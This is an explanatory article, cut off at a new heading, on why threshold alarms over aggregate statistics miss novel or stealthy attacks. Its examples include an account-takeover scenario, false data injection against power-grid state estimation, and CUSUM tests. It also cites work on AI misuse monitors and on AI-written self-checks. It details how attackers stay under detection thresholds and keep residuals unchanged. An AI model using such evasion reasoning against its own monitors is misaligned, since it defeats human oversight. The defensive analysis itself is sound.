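# Why threshold alarms on aggregate statistics miss novel attacks, and what content inspection and human review add

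## How a threshold alarm on an aggregate statistic works

A threshold alarm is one of the simplest tools in security monitoring. Software counts or averages what happens on a network, in a factory or on an online service, and alerts a person when the result crosses a preset limit. Operators use these alarms to look for break-ins, fraud, sabotage and misuse, usually alongside other methods such as content inspection (examining what individual events say or do, by rule, classifier or language model) and human review, in which a person reads events and judges whether they are harmful. The alarm's weakness is that it measures volume rather than harm, so an attack can do great damage while barely changing the statistic. This is a particular worry with attacks that nobody had in mind when choosing the statistic.

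The method is common enough to appear in European law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks, among others. Point 3.2.4 of its annex, which the compliance vendor Cyberday reproduces in *3.2.4*, requires them to set alarm thresholds "where appropriate" and ensure that a qualified response follows an alarm.

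### From events to an alarm

The monitor works in a fixed order:

1. Software records events. On a computer network the record is often a flow record, a one-line summary of a connection between two machines. The example that Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) print in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* holds the time, the protocol, the two addresses and ports, and the number of bytes each way. It holds nothing of what the machines sent.
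2. The software reduces many records to an aggregate statistic, meaning one number computed from many events: a daily total, an average, an error measure.
3. It compares the statistic with a fixed threshold. The same value always gives the same decision.
4. If the value lies above the line, an alarm goes to a person or to another program. Otherwise nothing happens.

Step 2 discards most of the information. The alarm cannot distinguish between two days with the same total, even if what happened on them was very different.

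To set the threshold, the operator needs a baseline, which is a record or model of normal activity to compare new activity against. An attack's footprint is the change it causes in the statistic. The size of the footprint can be unrelated to the harm. For example, one stolen password may add a single login to a count of millions. A novel attack is a kind of attack that the operator did not use when choosing the statistic, fitting the baseline or setting the threshold.

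Two probabilities describe the monitor's performance. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no attack. It needs a unit, such as per day or per event, because the same percentage produces far more false alarms when applied to each of a million log lines than to one daily total. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm when there is an attack. Operators can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, which is plentiful. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the attack's footprint, and any single figure applies only to the attacks in the test set used to measure it.

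### A service with 5,000 accounts

Suppose an online service has 5,000 accounts, and each makes an average of two requests a day that look mildly suspicious but are innocent. The daily total of these requests then averages 10,000. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, which is 100 here. On most days the total falls between 9,900 and 10,100.

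The operator sets the threshold at 10,300, three standard deviations above the average, following a convention from industrial quality control. According to NIST, the American standards institute, a normally distributed quantity lands more than three standard deviations above its mean 0.135% of the time. A Poisson distribution with a mean this large is close to normal, so the alarm goes off falsely on 0.135% of days, or about once in two years.

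Real counts usually vary more than this because accounts do not act independently. Customers come back from holidays together, and a faulty app can send the same request a thousand times. If the underlying average also drifts by about 2%, or 200 requests, from day to day, the standard deviation of the total becomes the square root of 100² + 200², or about 224, because variances add. The threshold of 10,300 is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. The table gives the expected number of false alarms for both cases, assuming a normal distribution.

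| Alarm above | False alarms a year, standard deviation 100 | False alarms a year, standard deviation 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,100 | 58 | 120 |
| 10,200 | 8 | 68 |
| 10,300 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 10,400 | 0.01 | 13 |

The operator of the more variable service would have to set the threshold at about 10,670 to get back to one false alarm in two years.

The false alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its width. According to *Probability Limits on Control Charts*, a page by the statistics software maker JMP, 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, against 98.2% for a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If the remaining 1.8% all lies in that tail, a three-sigma line produces a false alarm about every eight weeks. Bridges and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a detector that modelled real network traffic,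 summarised every 30 seconds, as normally distributed. They could not hold the number of alerts to the level they had set, and took this as a sign that the model fitted the traffic badly.

### Why the line cannot simply come down

Lowering the threshold catches smaller attacks but also raises more false alarms, and false alarms can grow much faster than detections. A monitor that already catches half of all attacks can at most double the number it catches, but lowering the threshold from 10,300 to 10,200 multiplies the false alarms by 17, even under the optimistic Poisson assumption.

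Eight false alarms a year may still be acceptable for one daily total, since so few will not exhaust anyone. False alarms become a problem when an organisation watches many things at once. Bridges and colleagues describe a system with about 2,500 detectors that together produce some two million scores in five hours. They prove that if the baseline is right, and the operator alerts on every value for which the probability of a value at least as unusual is β or less, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of scores. With β at 0.00135, the figure that gives the 5,000-account service one false alarm in two years, the expected number for their system is at most 2,700 alerts in five hours.

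How many of those alerts would be real? In 2000 Stefan Axelsson gave the standard answer, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, with ¬ for "not". Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

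P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / ( P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I) )

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | ¬I) the false-alarm rate. Put in a perfect detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and the result is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.0000099998), or two thirds. So even a detector that misses nothing must stay silent on all but one in 100,000 innocent records if two alarms in three are to be real. With a detection rate of 0.7 the share of real alarms slips to 58%. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 it collapses to about 2%. (The conference version, Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, prints the first of these results as "0.66%". That is a slip for 66%.)

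*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate. Axelsson's installation starts at odds of about 1 to 50,000. A detector that catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 multiplies those odds by 100,000, which gives 2 to 1. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is only 1,000 and the odds are 1 to 50.

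Axelsson's inputs were guesses, and he called them subjective. His figures are also per record, so they do not apply directly to a daily total, but his argument still does. Suppose the 5,000-account service is attacked on one day in 1,000, and each attack is large enough to set off the alarm. If the daily total has Poisson variation, a threshold of 10,300 means about 43% of alarms are real, and lowering it to 10,200 reduces that to about 4%.

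Axelsson also compared his requirement with the detectors that researchers had tested by then. The anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that matched known attack patterns came close, though he doubted that the result would hold outside the test. More recent data from a working security team also show that very few alerts relate to successful attacks, as those older systems' false-alarm rates would suggest. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's tools raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. The rest were not all false alarms. At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that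 failed, and another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The data also come from a single site with an unusually open network.

The same constraint shapes monitoring of AI services. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assume that whoever runs an AI agent can tolerate only a fixed rate of false positives, and they score each monitor by how much misuse it catches while flagging under 10% of harmless conversations. They also warn that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful conversation but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

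Operators under this pressure tend to adjust their monitors to raise fewer alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, including exclusions that tell a rule to ignore a circumstance that keeps producing false alarms. Maintainers added such exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Broadening rules, by contrast, can burden analysts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules written to match a more general trait of malicious behaviour, which is meant to widen coverage, gave analysts significantly more unnecessary work. Both studies concern rules that inspect traffic or log records, not thresholds on totals, so they are evidence about the pressure on operators but only indirect evidence about where operators set thresholds.

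Because the base rate of attacks in Axelsson's installation is so low, the probability that a record without an alarm is innocent is at least 0.99998, and it would be that high even if the monitor were switched off. A long period without alarms is therefore almost no evidence of whether the monitor works.

### Why operators use them anyway

Threshold monitors need little computation, which matters at the volumes that large networks produce. Keeping a running total takes one addition per event, and the decision takes one comparison. Bridges and colleagues mention an enterprise that monitors only part of its flow logs and still has to handle 4 to 7 gigabytes a second. No staff could read that much data, but a monitor can compute a simple statistic on it in close to real time.

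Threshold alarms are also predictable. With a sound baseline, the operator can calculate the false-alarm rate before switching the monitor on and decide how many people are needed to answer the alarms. If alarms then come much more often than calculated, either something unusual is happening or the baseline is out of date.

An auditor can check every decision afterwards by comparing the value of the statistic with the threshold. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran rely on a similar property of written detection rules, where the text of the rule determines whether a given record raises an alert. A human reviewer or a language model, however, may judge the same case differently on two occasions.

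Privacy is another reason to monitor aggregate statistics, since a monitor can count requests without opening them. A flow record contains no message text, though it does show who connected to whom and when, which can itself be sensitive. Companies that would never let their staff read customers' messages are usually willing to count them.

Threshold alarms do catch faults, floods of traffic and crude attacks that rely on repetition, because these change the total. A script that sent the 5,000-account service an extra 5,000 suspicious requests in a day would put the total 50 standard deviations above its average, and any sensible threshold would catch it, even if the operator had never seen that kind of flood before. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an attacker took over a database server in November 2021 and used it to scan at least 250 outside machines, which set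 off an alert, and to make 1,069 login attempts, which set off 1,069 more.

The quieter attacks are the problem. Of the 11 successful attacks at that centre during the four years of alert data, the network alerts could not have revealed 4. A threshold alarm on an aggregate statistic can miss an attack in four ways:

- The attack leaves the statistic exactly where it was, for instance by replacing one kind of activity with the same amount of another.
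- The attack moves the statistic, but by less than the distance that ordinary variation forces the operator to leave below the line.
- The attack is novel, and its effects appear in something that the operator never thought to measure.
- The attacker knows where the line is, or can work it out, and stays under it on purpose.

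## Attacks that leave the statistic exactly unchanged

Suppose an attacker takes over 100 accounts on the 5,000-account service and locks out their owners. The attacker uses one of the accounts to send exactly as many suspicious requests as the 100 owners would have sent that day, about 200. The daily total of suspicious requests is the same as it would have been without the attack, because it does not depend on which accounts sent them. Lowering the threshold does not help, because at any threshold the alarm is no more likely to go off during this attack than on an ordinary day.

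### The limit on any detector

There is a general limit on how well any monitor can do with the data it receives. It depends on the total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of the data when there is no attack, and Q the distribution when there is one. For any set A of possible values, P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities that the data fall in A. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any choice of A can produce:

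TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over every possible value x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common.

A monitor with a fixed rule raises an alarm on some set A of values. Its false-alarm rate α is then P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The gap between them cannot be larger than the largest possible gap, so:

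detection rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The same holds for a monitor that decides partly at random. This is a standard result, which *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) credits to earlier work on hypothesis testing.

A small example shows the limit at work. Say a statistic can only be low, medium or high, with these probabilities:

| Value | Days without an attack | Days with an attack |
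|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% |
| Medium | 20% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 15% |

The differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, and half their sum is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. A monitor that raises an alarm on medium and high values has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a detection rate of 40%. That gap of 10 points is the largest that any rule based on this statistic can achieve. If the monitor raises an alarm only on high values, the rates are 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 points.

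*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the limit to software that tries to tell whether a student or an AI system wrote an essay. If at least one student's writing is at a distance of only 0.05 from the AI system's, and the university wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for every student, the software can catch at most 6% of the AI-written essays. These numbers are illustrative, but the limit applies to any software that has only the one essay to work with, however good it is.

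Real detectors can fall far below this limit. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example from privacy research, where the task is to work out whether a model's training data included a particular record. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit on the detection rate was 10.1%, but the best possible test in the paper's calculations reached only between 0.22% and 0.24%. This can happen because the total variation distance is the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the gap at very low false-alarm rates can be much smaller. Security monitors usually have to work at very low false-alarm rates, as Axelsson's calculation showed, so the limit will often overstate how well they can detect attacks.

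### What the summary leaves out

Reducing data to a statistic can shrink the total variation distance but never increase it. Anyone who has the raw data can compute the statistic, so any alarm rule that uses the statistic is also a rule about the raw data. The best rule based on the statistic therefore cannot beat the best rule based on the raw data, and it can do worse because many rules about the raw data need details that the statistic has lost.

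In the example above, suppose the software no longer distinguishes low from medium values. The probability of a high value is still 10% without an attack and 15% with one, but the distance falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the attack had only turned some low days into medium ones, the distance would have fallen to 0.

The attack on the 100 accounts leaves the total unchanged but is visible in the raw data. One account has made about 200 suspicious requests, while the average is two, so counting suspicious requests for each account would reveal the attack immediately.

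Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how much such extra information can recover. They studied programs that AI agents had written to play games, run a simulated online service and do other tasks, along with the agents' own checks meant to detect when something went wrong. The researchers changed the environment, selected the cases where a program lost more than half of its performance, and counted how often its checks raised no alarm. These changes were not attacks, but the monitoring problem is the same.

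In one case the program was playing Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of its checks confirmed that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine, so it never reached another one. The check had nothing to test, and no alarm went off while the number of rescues fell to zero. The drop was visible in the record of the game.

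The researchers then left the programs unchanged and added more statistics from the same records to the checks. The table shows the share of failures that raised no alarm.

| Statistics added to the program's own checks | Seaquest | Simulated online service | Kangaroo (a second arcade game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| Chosen with knowledge of the change | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| The same number, unrelated to the change | 50% | 63% | 48% |
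| 32 chosen at random | 4% | 4% | 15% |

Choosing statistics at random matters most for novel attacks, because nobody can pick statistics to fit a change they do not know about. In these records a change usually affected many things at once, so 32 random statistics were likely to include a useful one. An attacker trying to leave no trace would presumably affect fewer things.

Changing the threshold did much less. In Seaquest, the researchers raised an alarm whenever a check's failure rate fell outside its usual range. This still missed 61% of the failures, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged runs. When they also counted how often each check passed, the misses fell to 15%, with false alarms on 4%. However, they had chosen these settings on the same data. With the settings held fixed, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures in other programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 48% in programs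 by six other models.

Tracking more statistics can also cause more false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the resulting monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm on 99.8% of unchanged runs.

Sometimes the statistic leaves out how readings relate to each other. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) simulated an attack on a sensor whose prediction errors normally look like random noise. Each false error had the same average and spread as real noise, and any two were independent. But in every second group of three consecutive errors, the product of the three was never negative, whereas with real noise it would be negative half the time. A standard test on the size of the errors and a test that compared them in pairs both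 missed the attack, but a test on three errors at a time caught it.

That test could still miss a pattern that appears only across four or more errors. Detecting longer patterns takes more computation and data, and collecting more data delays the alarm. Marelli and colleagues suggest running a fast version for obvious attacks alongside a slow one for subtle attacks.

### When the records themselves are identical

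Better analysis cannot detect an attack that leaves the same records as normal activity. Suppose an employee backs up a folder to a storage provider, and on another day a thief uses the employee's computer to copy a folder of trade secrets to the same provider. If the files are the same size and the timing is ordinary, the two flow records may differ only in the date, and then no analysis of them can show which folder held the secrets.

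Marelli and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if it leaves every statistical property of a system's output unchanged. The total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the attack is then 0, so any monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, state the same limit for a service that many coordinated accounts are quietly mapping. They conclude that the defender must bring in new information, disclose less, or accept some leakage.

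Whether two records are identical depends on what the operator chose to record. The files' contents would distinguish the backup from the theft, and a log of which folders the computer opened might too.

### False data in a power grid

The best-known example of an attack that leaves the statistic unchanged comes from electricity grids. A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it works out the grid's state from meter readings, which is called state estimation. Operators use the result to decide, for instance, whether a generator should produce more. Because meters fail, the software also tests whether the readings are consistent with each other and raises an alarm if they are not. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can introduce errors of any size without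 triggering this alarm.

They used a simplified model that engineers call the DC power flow model, in which the readings depend linearly on the state:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings and x is the list of n unknowns, usually voltage angles at different points in the grid. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on each unknown. It follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of the lines. The term e is the random error of the meters.

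The software estimates x by weighted least squares. It finds the values that fit the readings best, with more weight on accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are one divided by the error variance of each meter. The software then computes the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. An alarm goes off if the norm of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the squared norm follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose τ to give any desired false-alarm rate.

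Now let an attacker add Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The new estimate is:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

So the estimate is wrong by exactly c. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Whatever the size of c, this equals the old residual in every entry, so no other test on the residual would do better than the norm.

The reason is easiest to see with a single unknown. Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same power flow and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 megawatts. H is then a column of three ones, and the least-squares estimate is the average. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 megawatts, a threshold of about 0.30 megawatts on the norm of the residual gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per set of readings.

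| Change | Readings | Estimate | Norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| 5 added to the first meter | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 added to the first two meters | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 added to all three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.14 |

The residual measures only how much the meters disagree, so it doesn't change when all three are wrong by the same amount.

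Changing two meters sets off the alarm, but the response can make things worse. A common procedure is to discard the reading furthest from its predicted value and estimate again. Here that reading comes from the third meter, the only one the attacker did not change. The remaining two agree on 15.0, and the norm falls back to 0.14. Engineers knew that faulty meters could cause this mistake and had developed better ways to find bad readings, but Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods start with the same test on the residual, so an attack that passes the test avoids them all.

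Whether an operator can tell the falsified readings from normal ones depends on what the operator knows about the grid. Readings of 15.1, 14.9 and 15.0 are exactly what untampered meters would show if the true flow were 15. If a flow of 15 is plausible, the readings don't reveal the attack. But if the flow has stayed between 9 and 11 all year, an operator who looks at the estimate itself has good reason to be suspicious. Liu and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Kosut and others, which compares the estimate with prior knowledge of which states are likely.

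### How much access the attacker needs

An attacker does not need to control every meter. The three meters in the example all measure the same thing, but in a real grid each meter's reading depends only on its immediate surroundings. Most entries of H are therefore zero, and so are most entries of Hc if the attacker wants to change only a few of the unknowns.

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids. The largest has 1,122 meters and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. To put a chosen error into one chosen unknown in this grid, the attacker needed to alter 10 meters in most cases, less than 1% of the total. No unknown needed more than 27 meters if the attacker did not care what happened to the other unknowns. Putting errors into ten chosen unknowns at once required altering between 55 and 140 meters. If the attacker would accept any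 wrong estimate, altering four meters was enough in all five grids.

These figures are for an attacker who can pick the most useful meters. When the researchers chose meters at random instead, 30% of the meters in the 300-bus grid were enough for an attack in about 60% of trials, even when any wrong estimate counted as a success. In a 118-bus grid, the figure was about 10%.

The researchers doubted that the attack was an immediate danger. An attacker has to know H, which usually only the control centre has, and which changes whenever the operator takes a line out of service for maintenance or equipment fails. The attacker also has to alter readings from meters in protected places such as substations, or intercept them on the way. The effect on a large grid may be more limited than the linear model predicts, because real grids are nonlinear. Experienced operators may also notice that something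 is wrong. The earlier conference version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), was more alarming and warned that the errors could lead to blackouts over large areas.

Researchers still study this attack. *ROAM* (2026), a proposal for defending grids, calls false data injection especially dangerous because it can get past conventional tests for bad data. A related attack adds errors that do change the residual but keep it just under the threshold.

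### Protecting some of the meters

If the operator protects certain meters from tampering, the attacker can only use errors Hc that are zero at those meters. Each protected meter adds one equation that c must satisfy. With enough independent equations, the only solution is c = 0, so no attack of this form is possible.

In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough. If the third meter must keep reading 10.0, the attacker's best option is to alter the other two, as in the table, which gives a norm of 4.1. The operator should then trust the protected meter rather than discard it. The 300-bus grid has 300 unknowns, so the operator would have to protect at least 300 of the 1,122 meters, chosen so that their readings alone determine the state. Protecting fewer still reduces the attacker's choices.

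The protection has to cover the whole path of a reading, because a locked substation does not help if the attacker can change the reading on its way to the control centre. The operator also needs the right matrix H, since the test compares the readings with what H predicts.

### Adding an independent measurement

Adding a meter can have the same effect as protecting an existing one. Suppose the operator adds a fourth meter to the example, and it reads 10.0 while the attacker has raised the other three readings by 5. The norm is now 4.3, far above the threshold. Grid operators can use phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, for this purpose.

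The new meter helps only if the attacker cannot alter it too. An attacker who controls all four meters can add 5 to each, and the norm is as low as before. Adding meters does not reduce the number of ways to choose c unless the attacker cannot alter some of them. *ROAM* notes that phasor measurement units send their data over wide-area networks, which are also open to attack.

Cao and colleagues give recent evidence on independent measurements, though from software rather than a grid. In one task, a program compiled a daily report from several simulated applications and could not observe whether the report was correct. Codex wrote sixteen programs whose checks missed 95% of the failures. The researchers then told Codex that only a failed check would call it back to make repairs. The new programs compared the answers from independent requests for data. They missed none of their 122 failures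 and raised no alarms on unchanged days.

This result is uncertain because the study used only 12 different changes for this task, and the 95% interval for the share of missed failures runs from 0 to 37%. Three other models that received the same instruction still wrote checks that missed between 84% and 100% of failures. Nobody was trying to falsify the answers, so the study did not test what happens when an attacker controls both sources that a check compares.

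### Adding a secret test signal

Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the commands that control a machine or process, and checks that the readings respond to it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes it as a popular defence against replay attacks, in which the attacker sends the control centre old readings to hide what is happening now. Old readings contain the response to an old signal, so they don't match the current one even if they are otherwise normal. *DynaMark* (2025) applies watermarking to the controllers of industrial machine tools.

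For example, an operator could raise or lower a flow by 0.2 megawatts at random times. Live readings would follow these changes, but a recording from last week would not. This works only if the attacker cannot learn the pattern of changes and imitate the response. The changes also disturb the process slightly, and if they are too small, noise will hide them.

Watermarking does not solve the problem that Liu and colleagues found. If the attacker adds 5 to each live reading, the readings still rise and fall by 0.2 at the right times. In a linear system the added error does not change the response to the signal, so the check passes.

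The operator can, however, help detect added errors by secretly changing the system so that the attacker's copy of H is out of date, which researchers call moving target defence. Suppose the operator of the three meters secretly switches the third one to report twice the true value. The honest readings are now 10.1, 9.9 and 20.0, and the norm is still 0.14. An attacker unaware of the switch adds 5 to each reading, and the norm rises to 2.9. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have had to add 10 to the third reading instead of 5.

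*ROAM* proposes to do this continually, by changing which sensor reports under which identity. Its software learns from the grid's behaviour when to make each change. A change works only until the attacker figures out the new arrangement, so the operator has to make changes faster than the attacker can learn them.

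## Attacks too small to cross the threshold

An attack can change the statistic and still go unnoticed if the change is smaller than ordinary daily variation. Suppose an attacker adds 50 suspicious requests a day to the 5,000-account service. This raises the average daily total by half a standard deviation, from 10,000 to 10,050. The threshold of 10,300 is still 2.5 standard deviations above the new average. The total crosses it on 0.62% of days, so the mean wait for an alarm is about 161 days. By then the attacker has sent about 8,000 requests.

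When the alarm does go off, it is weak evidence of an attack. The total crosses the threshold on 0.135% of days without an attack and on 0.62% of days with one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 4.6. The operator sees slightly more than 10,300 suspicious requests and may well attribute the total to chance, even though about 50 of them are the attacker's.

If the underlying average also drifts by 2% from day to day, the threshold is about 10,670. The same attack then raises the alarm on only 0.28% of days, so the mean wait for an alarm is about 360 days.

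### Why larger totals hide more

If n events vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, their variances add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n. When a service grows a hundredfold, its total also grows a hundredfold, but the random variation in the total grows only tenfold. That increase still lets a larger number of harmful events go unnoticed. The table shows this dilution for three services whose accounts all behave like those in the example.

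| Accounts | Average daily total | Standard deviation | Attack of half a standard deviation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 requests | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 requests | 0.05% |
| 50,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 requests | 0.005% |

With a threshold three standard deviations above the average, all three attacks take an average of 161 days to set off the alarm. If each harmful request does the same damage, the attack on the largest service does a hundred times more damage before the alarm goes off than the attack on the smallest, even though the alarm on the largest service looks a hundred times more sensitive when attacks are measured as a share of all requests.

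An attack of fixed size becomes harder to detect as the service grows. On the service with 500,000 accounts, 50 extra requests a day amount to only 0.05 standard deviations. The alarm goes off on 0.16% of days, barely more often than with no attack.

These figures assume that accounts act independently. Variation that affects many accounts at once grows in proportion to the total instead of to its square root. If the largest service's average drifts by 2% a day, half a standard deviation is about a million requests.

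### A separate line for each account

One remedy is to count each account's suspicious requests separately and raise an alarm if any account makes 13 or more in a day. An innocent account averages two a day, and the Poisson probability that it reaches 13 is about 1 in 4.8 million. With 5,000 accounts, this alarm would go off falsely on 0.10% of days, a rate similar to that of the alarm on the total.

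How well this works depends on how the 50 extra requests are distributed over accounts:

| Accounts involved | Extra requests from each | Days with an alarm | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Nearly all | 1 day |
| 5 | 10 | 86% | 1.2 days |
| 10 | 5 | 1.2% | 84 days |
| 25 | 2 | 0.12% | 810 days |
| 50 | 1 | 0.11% | 910 days |

With no attack, the per-account alarm goes off after about 970 days on average, so it barely detects the last two attacks. The alarm on the total takes 161 days in every row, which is far slower than the per-account alarm when the attack is concentrated and faster when it is spread thinly. An operator can run both, but will then get false alarms on about 0.24% of days.

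### Adding up small excesses

Adding more accounts to a total increases its variation without capturing any more of the attack, whereas adding more days increases both, as long as the attack continues. Over 30 days the attacker sends 1,500 extra requests, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 100 × √30, or 548. The extra requests therefore amount to 2.7 standard deviations over 30 days, compared with 0.5 in a single day.

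A monthly total has the drawback that the operator must wait for the month to end, even if the attack is large. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by updating a running sum every day. Let x be the day's total, and express its distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − 10,000) / 100

The running sum S then follows the rule:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h, and then resets S to zero. The constant k is called the allowance. For totals of 10,080, 10,040 and 9,950, z is 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5. With an allowance of 0.25, S starts at zero, rises to 0.55 and then 0.70, and returns to zero because S cannot go below zero.

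The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Gualandi and Papadopoulos explain in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems* that it must exceed the normal average of the quantity the test adds up, and that a larger allowance makes the test less sensitive to small deviations. They measure false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of samples between false alarms. Raising h increases the average run length but also makes the test less sensitive.

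A common choice for k is half the shift that the operator most wants to catch, which is 0.25 here. To find h, the operator can use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. If μ is the footprint in standard deviations, Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166, then:

mean wait ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

With h at 8.01, b is 9.176. Without an attack, Δ is −0.25, and the mean wait is (98.3 − 4.59 − 1) / 0.125, or about 742 days, the same as for the fixed threshold. With 50 extra requests a day, Δ is +0.25, and the mean wait is (0.01 + 4.59 − 1) / 0.125, or about 29 days. The table compares the two alarms for other attacks.

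| Extra requests a day | Mean wait, threshold of 10,300 | Mean wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 741 days | 742 days |
| 10 | 536 days | 265 days |
| 25 | 336 days | 84 days |
| 50 | 161 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 44 days | 11 days |
| 300 | 2 days | 3 days |

When Δ is zero, as with 25 extra requests, the formula reduces to b². CUSUM detects small, lasting attacks much faster and large ones slightly more slowly.

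Researchers have proposed CUSUM for several kinds of security monitoring. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, report that most proposed detectors for power grids judge one measurement at a time, and that others use CUSUM to detect attacks faster and more reliably. However long CUSUM adds up residuals, it cannot detect the false data attack that Liu and colleagues described, because that attack leaves the residual unchanged. Kurt and colleagues instead use a model that predicts each state of the grid from the previous one, so that a sudden false change of state does not match the prediction.

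### Short attacks and very small ones

If the attacker sends 50 extra requests a day for one week and then stops, each day adds 0.5 to z, so the attack can add at most 3.5 to the running sum. The sum reaches the line at 8.01 only if ordinary variation has already raised it to about 4.5, and after the attack it tends to fall again. The fixed threshold has only a 4.3% chance of triggering an alarm during that week. If the attacker sent all 350 extra requests on a single day, the chance would be 69%.

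An attack can also escape by being very small. If it adds fewer than 25 requests a day, it does not offset the allowance of 0.25, so the running sum tends to fall during the attack. The alarm then goes off only after a run of unusually busy days. At 10 extra requests a day, the mean wait for an alarm is 265 days. False alarms come every 742 days even without an attack, so many of the alarms would have little to do with the attack.

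The operator could retune CUSUM for such attacks, but would gain little. With an allowance of 0.05 and h at 17.7, false alarms stay about 740 days apart, and the mean time to detect an attack of 10 requests a day falls only from 265 to 207 days. The mean time to detect an attack of 50 requests a day rises from 29 to 39 days.

CUSUM also accumulates errors in the baseline. If the service gains a few customers and its average without any attack rises to 10,050, the test raises an alarm after about 29 days, as it would for the attack. A rise of half a percent is easy to miss when fitting a baseline, so the operator may have to accept either more false alarms than the formula predicts or a less sensitive test.

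### Rare and weak effects

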